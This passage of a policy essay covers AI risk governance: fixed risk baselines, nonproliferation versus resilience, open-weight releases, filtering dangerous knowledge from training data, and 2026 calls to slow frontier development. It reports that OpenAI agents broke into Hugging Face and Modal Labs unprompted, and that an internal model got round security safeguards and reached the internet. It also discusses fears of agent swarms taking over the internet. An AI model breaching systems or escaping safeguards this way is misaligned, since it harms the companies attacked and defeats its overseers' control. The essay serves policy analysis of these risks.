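### Fixed baselines and ceilings

One way to address creeping risk is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline. OpenAI already does this in part. Its High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, keeps that date. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as a reference point in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In the table of five releases, a rule that allowed risk to rise no more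 than 25% above the starting point would block the third model, even though it is only 10% riskier than the second.

But a fixed baseline is not enough to decide what to do once other models have passed it. Comparing a model with what was available in 2021 shows how dangerous it is, whereas whether withholding it would protect anyone depends on what people can download today. Developers therefore need both comparisons. OpenAI's framework uses the first to decide when a model needs strong safeguards, and allows the second as a reason to relax them.

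An absolute ceiling would be firmer, since a developer could not release a model above a certain level of danger whatever its rivals had done. OpenAI comes close to this for Critical capabilities, promising to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But its clause about careless rivals also covers Critical capabilities, so the ceiling is not absolute.

Anthropic's objection to binding itself in this way is serious. If dangerous models are already public, a ceiling that applies only to careful companies loses them customers and influence and may not make anyone safer. The objection is much weaker for a capability that no public model has yet, because the company's own decision then determines whether people can get it. A ceiling could therefore apply strictly to new capabilities, while those that have already spread are judged by marginal risk.

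*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. That threshold would have missed GLM-5.3, which was behind the closed model Mythos 5 at building attacks but ahead of every other model that a criminal could download. The best closed model is not really available to someone who wants to avoid monitoring, so an open-weight model should also face strict tests when it is much more capable than other open-weight models.

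Somebody would also have to track the total risk. A single company sees only its own 10% and has no authority over the four earlier releases. For now, the developer making the fifth release decides for itself whether to count them. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up of risk is especially plausible without a regulator or other body to monitor it. Such a body could set the fixed baseline, test new models against it and announce when a series of small increases has used up the allowance.

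## If access cannot be restricted for long, what should be done?

A body that tracked the total risk from AI models would still have to decide what to do about it. Some analysts favor nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists for as long as possible. Others would focus on resilience, society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm even when attackers have the capability. Some researchers are trying to build open-weight models that never learn the dangerous material.

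### Guarding chips, weights and safeguards

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in detail for nonproliferation. They expect the great powers to deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. They want governments to limit what terrorists and small pariah states can do, because such groups are less predictable.

One proposal is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient and any planned transfers, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where their owners said. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could use signal delays to locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut it down if it was in the wrong country.

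They also want AI companies to guard their weights well enough to stop terrorist groups from stealing them and employees from leaking them on principle. They don't think companies can keep out the most capable governments without years of effort and the loss of many foreign researchers. In their view, publishing dangerous weights could be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon. They therefore suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

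One proposal for closed models is to combine filters, identity checks on customers and mandatory government tests of the safeguards. Officials would have to take part in the tests because governments classify much of what they know about weapons of mass destruction.

Chip controls make it harder to train a dangerous model, but running a published one takes far fewer chips. The plan therefore depends heavily on the ban on publishing weights. A similar ban for models that can hack would come too late to contain GLM-5.3's hacking capabilities.

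In biology, governments would have to agree on how to test whether a model matches an expert virologist before they could agree on a ban. The leading models of 2025 did far better on written questions than at helping novices in the laboratory, and some open-weight models have probably matched them since. Those open-weight models might already break a ban based on written questions without breaking one based on laboratory trials.

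### Why restrictions tend to grow

Toner's imagined history, in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, shows how such a plan could go wrong. Suppose a dangerous model takes 16,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms halve that number every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition. Then 1,000 chips would be enough after three years and about 60 after six, even if the chips never improved. Officials who began by watching a few large companies would eventually have to watch small businesses and university departments too.

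In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium, yet controlling it has still taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They see no such bottleneck in AI, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the most advanced models within months. To contain dangerous capabilities, governments would have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and limit access to capable closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

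They also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One technical advance that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and a country that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. Hendrycks and colleagues do propose several layers of protection, but every layer controls access, so none of them helps a hospital once an attacker has the model.

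The United States has tried to contain software before. It put export controls on encryption, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that could help someone start a pandemic would endanger people who had never used AI.

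### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

If attackers will get a capability anyway, society can still reduce the harm. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between making a harmful use less likely (avoidance), stopping it from succeeding (defence) and limiting the damage afterwards (remedy).

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails meant to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its computers. The company can make it harder to find out who its staff are and how to contact them. It can train them to recognise such emails, and let very few of them see its most sensitive files. It can also keep some misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief learns less. The same approach works for much larger dangers, as some of Bernardi and colleagues' examples show.

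| Danger | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | Make interference a crime; have social media users prove they are human | Teach the public about fake media; use tools that detect it | Investigate openly; rerun the election in extreme cases |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Cooperate across borders to catch attackers | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share information about attacks | Keep backup power in hospitals; rehearse repairs |
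| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human oversight and audits; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles; share reports of failures |

Most of these measures work whichever model the attacker uses, and some work even against attackers who have no AI. They also leave researchers and small companies free to use open-weight models.

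The main weakness of resilience measures is that they take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience, admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this makes restriction tempting even where it works less well.

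### Buying time and using it

Building resilience takes time, and restricting access can provide some of that time. The earlier worked example allows a rough comparison of the two. If safeguards stop 90% of misuse, one more month of lag prevents 0.9 units of harm. Getting defences ready a month sooner prevents 1 unit, as long as defenders still need longer than the lag.

The two are worth almost the same, so the better choice is whichever is easier to achieve. The first few months of delay may be easy, because a leading developer only has to keep its weights private. Later months may require the ever-wider controls that Toner warns about. Defences also cost money, but a hospital that has learned to install patches quickly can still do so when the next model arrives.

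The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues write in the April 2025 version of their paper that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution", although Toner takes them to want to prevent spread indefinitely. They value the time it gives policymakers to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner finds that other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, often want something modest, such as delaying open releases of new capabilities by a year or two.

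Supporters of resilience also accept some measures that slow a release. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies test frontier models with governments and outside experts, then release them in stages to give society more time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan accept voluntary testing for a similar reason. They regard export controls on chips as a modest step, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

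Pre-release testing is useful to both camps because people can prepare for a danger only if they know about it. Two American research agencies, for example, funded work to protect infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. The harder disagreement is about whether a government should ever stop a company from publishing its models' weights.

### The open letter of July 2026

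In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). According to Fortune (2026), the letter urged policymakers to promote open-weight models so that the United States keeps its technological lead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

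Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but its signatories think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see. They also expect a large community of researchers to find and fix problems, as happened with open-source software.

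Hugging Face is a good example of the point about defenders, because its staff had to use an open-weight model to investigate that month's break-in. The comparison with software is weaker. Most users of an open-source program want the repairs that volunteers make, but someone who downloaded a model to build a weapon will keep the dangerous version. Outside researchers can make later models safer, but they have no way to recall copies that people have already downloaded.

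The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That may be reasonable for fraud, where a government can learn from early cases, but it would be a bad rule for pandemics.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought stopping legitimate American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to be the criminals.

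He asked for tighter controls on chips going to China and for action against industrial-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He disputed the letter's claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted tests to find out.

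Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft rents out computers on which customers can run open-weight models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones.

Mandatory testing would also affect open-weight developers more than Amodei's even-handed wording suggests. If a closed model fails, its developer can still sell it under tighter restrictions, but the developer of an open-weight model that fails may have to retrain it or keep the weights private. So the same test would probably hold back more open-weight models than closed ones. A testing requirement is much narrower than a ban on open weights, but it would still stop some companies from publishing their weights, and the signatories would presumably object.

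### Would testing have to be global?

Amodei concedes that "to be effective, testing would need to be global", and that even the Chinese government would have to agree. Events in 2026 support this as far as keeping capabilities from criminals is concerned. An American testing law could not have stopped the Chinese developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 from publishing the weights. It could have kept American companies from hosting models that failed, but a criminal could have used a server abroad. Amodei makes much the same objection to a ban on business use.

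But he concedes too much if "effective" covers everything that testing does. A hospital in Ohio can act on an American warning whether or not China tests its models, and American developers can find faults in their own models without a treaty.

A purely American rule would also put American developers of open-weight models at a disadvantage. They would have to pay for testing and might have to withhold a model, while customers could download a comparable Chinese one. A global rule would largely remove this disadvantage.

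Amodei thinks China might cooperate to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks because they threaten China too. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. This reasoning is stronger for biology than for hacking. An engineered virus could easily reach the country that released it. Governments use hacking tools themselves, though, and may not want foreigners to measure how good theirs are. Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips, which could make its government less willing to cooperate on testing.

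Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States and China could agree on a safety standard more easily if both were publishing frontier open-weight models, because each government would then be giving up something comparable. If the United States had no such models, China might see a proposed standard as an excuse to cripple its AI industry.

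### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Open-weight models would be much less worrying if they lacked the dangerous capabilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some, they first removed documents on the subject from the training data.

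A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged the roughly 8% to 9% that contained several of them. In the strictest version of the experiment, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, so only about 5% of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

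The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one type of question about the removed subjects. These questions covered background knowledge and were harmless in themselves.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than safeguards added after training usually last. Even harmless further training, on Wikipedia articles, quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

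In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Casper said that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training. The experiment does not support a claim that strong. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a determined group could run a much larger one. The models were also small, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

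The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and they answered questions well when given a summary of the relevant research. Another safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can already find the right papers needs the model less. This is more reassuring about trained biologists than about novices, who might find the papers and still need a model to explain them.

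### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who would use it well, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with advanced virology and another without it, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both models from one training run. This is the AE Studio and Anthropic research that Amodei cited as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

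One method adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but training then changes mainly the module and often leaves the general weights unchanged. Most of what the model learns about virology is therefore stored in the module. The developer could delete the module before publishing the weights, and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own service.

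The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and attempts to restore the knowledge through retraining were about as ineffective as they were against models trained on filtered data. When half the documents had no label identifying their subject, the method isolated the dangerous knowledge more completely than filtering did.

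The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. Deleting the virology module hurt larger models more, relative to complete models of the same size, but they were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller models were. A frontier model might therefore lose most of its virology knowledge and still be better at virology than a small model that had kept all of its own. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they carried out real tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

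### Which capabilities could be removed?

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracing modified copies after release. Its review suggests that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science. Filtering does less to change a model's general habits, such as writing abusive text, and may also fail on very narrow topics. A version that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody knows how often a model can work out something dangerous from documents that each looked harmless.

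The ability to hack may be especially hard to remove, because a model has to understand a security flaw to repair it. Filtering training data looks more promising for biology, which is fortunate because a short delay helps less there than in software.

These methods work only if the other developers of capable open-weight models use them too, since criminals can choose the one model that still has the dangerous knowledge. But filtering burdens a developer much less than withholding a model does. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, it used little computing power and had no measured effect on unrelated abilities, and the developer could still publish the weights. A company that would never agree to withhold a model might therefore agree to use filtering.

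Hedlin wants the United States to develop such methods and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also wants the American government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Somebody would have to test the models to decide who qualified, which would give developers a commercial reason to want the tests.

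Those tests would have to be much tougher than current practice. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with hostile retraining before release. They are also unsure whether resistance to thousands of training steps is much of an obstacle, because an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker might find it harder to get suitable training data, but nobody has established that. The filter on gpt-oss failed, so a developer can't assume that its own has worked. It has to attack its model before publishing the weights, while it can still decide not to release them.

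## Can developers and governments choose to hold back?

Filtering training data and guarding weights limit what people can do with a model once it exists. Developers could also build the next model more slowly, which would give everyone more time. But if the technology is "inevitable" in the strongest sense, they can't choose to slow it down, because somebody will build it whatever all developers and governments decide. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was close to this view in January 2026. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he thought it was basically impossible to slow AI down because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By the end of November he had delayed the training of Anthropic's next model.

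### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the best-known general version of the idea of inevitability. His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively stop.

That condition allows for a catastrophe that ends research, or a worldwide decision to give it up. Bostrom also accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop something they could have.

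Bostrom's conjecture would be just as true if a capability arrived in 2527 as in 2027, so it supports the claim that AI capabilities will spread eventually, but not any claim about how many months that will take. The order in which technologies arrive also matters, since a vaccine is much more useful before the virus than after it. Bostrom himself thinks people should try to influence that order by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

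Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* in 2022, partly for people who feared AI but thought slowing it was hopeless. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, even without a worldwide agreement against it. AI Impacts later studied other technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives, such as nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose.

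These cases are good evidence against the idea that people build whatever is profitable as soon as they can, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Resistance was often limited to some places. Nuclear power, for example, stalled in the United States while France came to get most of its electricity from it. One country's refusal to build reactors still has some effect, because reactors built elsewhere can't be downloaded. AI models can be, so a single developer that publishes its weights can undo everyone else's restraint. Human cloning also had less money behind it than AI does, since nobody was earning billions from it when governments turned against it.

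Bostrom and Grace contradict each other less than they seem to. Bostrom's conjecture sets no deadline, so a technology that nobody has built yet does not refute it. Grace's argument requires only that technologies can be delayed.

### A moratorium that held and a treaty that failed

Two cases from biology in the 1970s give some idea of when restraint lasts. In 1974, soon after scientists learned to join DNA from different species, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics that they did not naturally have. No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. It ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the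 research, issued formal guidelines the next year.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States, which had abandoned its offensive programme in 1969, never restarted it.

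Berg's committee asked for a pause of only a few months, with a conference planned to settle what came next. Geneticists get credit for their results by publishing them, so anyone who cheated could have got credit only by revealing it. The main funder could also withhold money, and the scientists would probably have been the first to fall ill if an experiment had gone wrong. The treaty, by contrast, had no end date and no inspectors, and a government can benefit from a weapons programme it keeps secret. Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating.

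AI development has something in common with both cases. Few companies can train a frontier model, the computing clusters they use are hard to hide, and a model that escaped control would do so inside one of those companies first. But the companies work largely in secret and compete for enormous revenues, and no inspectorate checks how fast they are advancing.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors (recursive self-improvement). It wanted the world to have the option to pause. Fortune (2026) reported that its condition for a pause was that several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia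 Inquirer (2026).

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The headline refers to a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better individually by carrying on.

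A week later, employees of the frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. Willison (2026) reports that the number soon reached 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI responded that progress might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

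In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that the time had come to slow frontier AI development. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

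His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Puel notes that no AI developer had promised unilateral measures of this kind before, but considers them modest. Altman and Elon Musk supported the essay.

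President Trump resisted the calls for more oversight. Six developers made "morally binding" promises at the White House on 29 September as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and provides for oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

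Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a much stricter bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

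China's role has been small. The White House announced steps around a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed them. A hotline would help if a model escaped, but it would not commit either government to slowing down.

### Who has actually slowed down?

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had taken further steps by itself. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first major stage of training, from November to at least January so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more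 than 100 technical employees are moving to alignment and related work.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

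| Who | What | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused model training after the July breach | Done |
| OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | Done in September |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Under way |
| Anthropic | 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Promised, as an experiment |
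| Six developers in the White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Promised; no slowdown required |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI | Proposed |

The two leading American developers have slowed some of their own training, apparently for weeks rather than years. This shows that developers can slow down, but it is weak evidence that any of them can do so for long. The companies are also the main source of information about these slowdowns.

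### What happens to the lead?

Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead and everyone is improving at the same speed. If the leader halves its speed and its followers keep theirs, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the lead is gone in 12 months. The general formula is:

T = L / (f − r)

Here L is the lead in months, T is how long the lead lasts, and r and f are the leader's new speed and the followers' speed, both as fractions of the old speed. With Raschka's lag of three months instead of six, the lead would last half a year. If the followers slowed to three quarters of their old speed, a six-month lead would last two years, and if they slowed as much as the leader, the lead would never shrink.

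A single delay takes less from a developer's lead than a lasting slowdown does. A six-week delay would use up a quarter of a six-month lead, or half of a three-month one. Amodei calls a delay of that length "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The effect on criminals is less obvious. Suppose the leader would normally reach some dangerous capability in three months, and its followers publish their weights.

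| Leader's speed | Followers' speed | Leader has the capability | Followers publish it | Time for defenders to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| Half | Full | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Half | Three quarters | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Half | Half | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

If only the leader slows down, criminals get the capability in month 9 anyway, and defenders have half as long to prepare, but the leader gets three more months to make its own model safe. A developer that slows down alone therefore guards against loss of control much better than against misuse. It can make up for some of the lost warning time by telling defenders what it expects its next model to be able to do before building that model.

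How much the followers would slow depends on how they train their models. A company that relies on distillation cannot copy a model that doesn't exist yet, though it could still distill those already on sale. If it always stayed exactly six months behind the leader, it would publish the capability in month 12, not month 18. Followers that train their own models from scratch would hardly slow.

The evidence points to a mixture of distillation and training through practice. American officials accuse Moonshot of distillation, but Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking at least partly by letting it practise. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), believes that American developers have recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese developers are falling behind as a result. Raschka's general index had not shown the gap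 widening by early December.

Followers can also copy whichever developer is ahead, so if Anthropic slows down alone, they can learn from OpenAI's or Google's models. In that case, the second row of the table is probably closest to the truth. If all the leading American developers slowed together, the third row seems more likely, since Chinese companies have much less computing power and learn partly by copying them. Nobody has measured how much the Chinese companies would slow.

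The starting speeds may not be equal either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The pace estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

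The developers trailing Anthropic have probably sped up too, because otherwise the lag of open-weight models would have grown quickly during 2026, and the available measurements don't show that. If those developers had kept to their old pace, Anthropic could halve its speed and its lead would only stop growing.

### Should one developer stop alone?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic will be unable to stop AI after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits, one per generation, would total 84 days.

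Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, which a government agency could extend. Over six generations of models, the waits would total 12 to 18 months. He has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to improve alignment. By his reasoning, the legal wait might make a real difference, while the voluntary one is more of a demonstration. The legal wait would delay progress by less than 12 to 18 months, however, because researchers could keep working with older models.

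Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Supporters of this position call it SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

In the same comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives a simple argument for continuing development. Suppose a careful developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI first, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then seem to make a good outcome less likely.

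That argument assumes that stopping has no effect on the others. Suppose instead that it might persuade the whole industry to slow down, and that the chance of a good outcome would then be 95% (an invented figure). If the probability of persuading them is q, stopping is the better choice when:

0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

This is true when q is above about 57%. People who put the odds for carefully built AI well below 80% need much less confidence in their influence.

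The disagreement is therefore partly about how much one developer can influence the rest. Amodei thinks the influence is strong. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies usually then take much more interest in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

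Copying a safety practice also sets a company back much less than copying a halt. OpenAI has delayed training too, but because of its own security failures, so its delays are poor evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's example. A company that stopped completely on its own would risk a lot on very little evidence. A delay of a few weeks would risk much less and provide some evidence about whether rivals respond.

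### China, trust and money

People who worry about losing the lead usually have China in mind. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. As Mowshowitz summarises it, his answer is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The calculation above supports him on a delay of six weeks, but not on a year at half speed unless the followers slow down as well.

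Grace adds that AI development is not an ordinary arms race if the AI is likely to destroy whoever builds it. In that case, a country gains little by winning. This argument is persuasive to someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but much less so to someone who puts the chance at 1% and fears foreign domination more.

Promises to slow down are also hard to check. One reader of the November essay wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was going to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks any general pause would require credible proof of slowing.

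Embedded evaluators are the best answer so far, and the METR assessment was an early trial of a similar arrangement. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training and on unreleased models. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. An evaluator with this access could probably tell whether a company had postponed a training run. The public would still have to trust the evaluator, but that is better than having to trust the company.

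Others suspect Anthropic's motives. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause is convenient for a company already earning billions, because the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Before Anthropic delayed its own model, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, did not think the June statement was a genuine call to slow down. A delay that binds only Anthropic gives its rivals time to catch up, so it is hard to explain as a way of holding them back. But the current Claude models remain on sale, so the delay costs Anthropic less than it might seem. Amodei may be both sincere and self-interested in asking for rules that bind everyone, but his motives do not determine whether those rules are good.

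The remaining harm falls on people who would benefit from better AI sooner. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For a patient in that position, a year's delay to a medical breakthrough can be fatal. But postponing the next frontier model, unlike withdrawing one already in use, leaves everyone with the current models, which researchers can keep using to look for treatments. The harm grows with the length of the delay, so a long delay needs much better evidence of danger than a six-week one.

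### Someone has to act on the result

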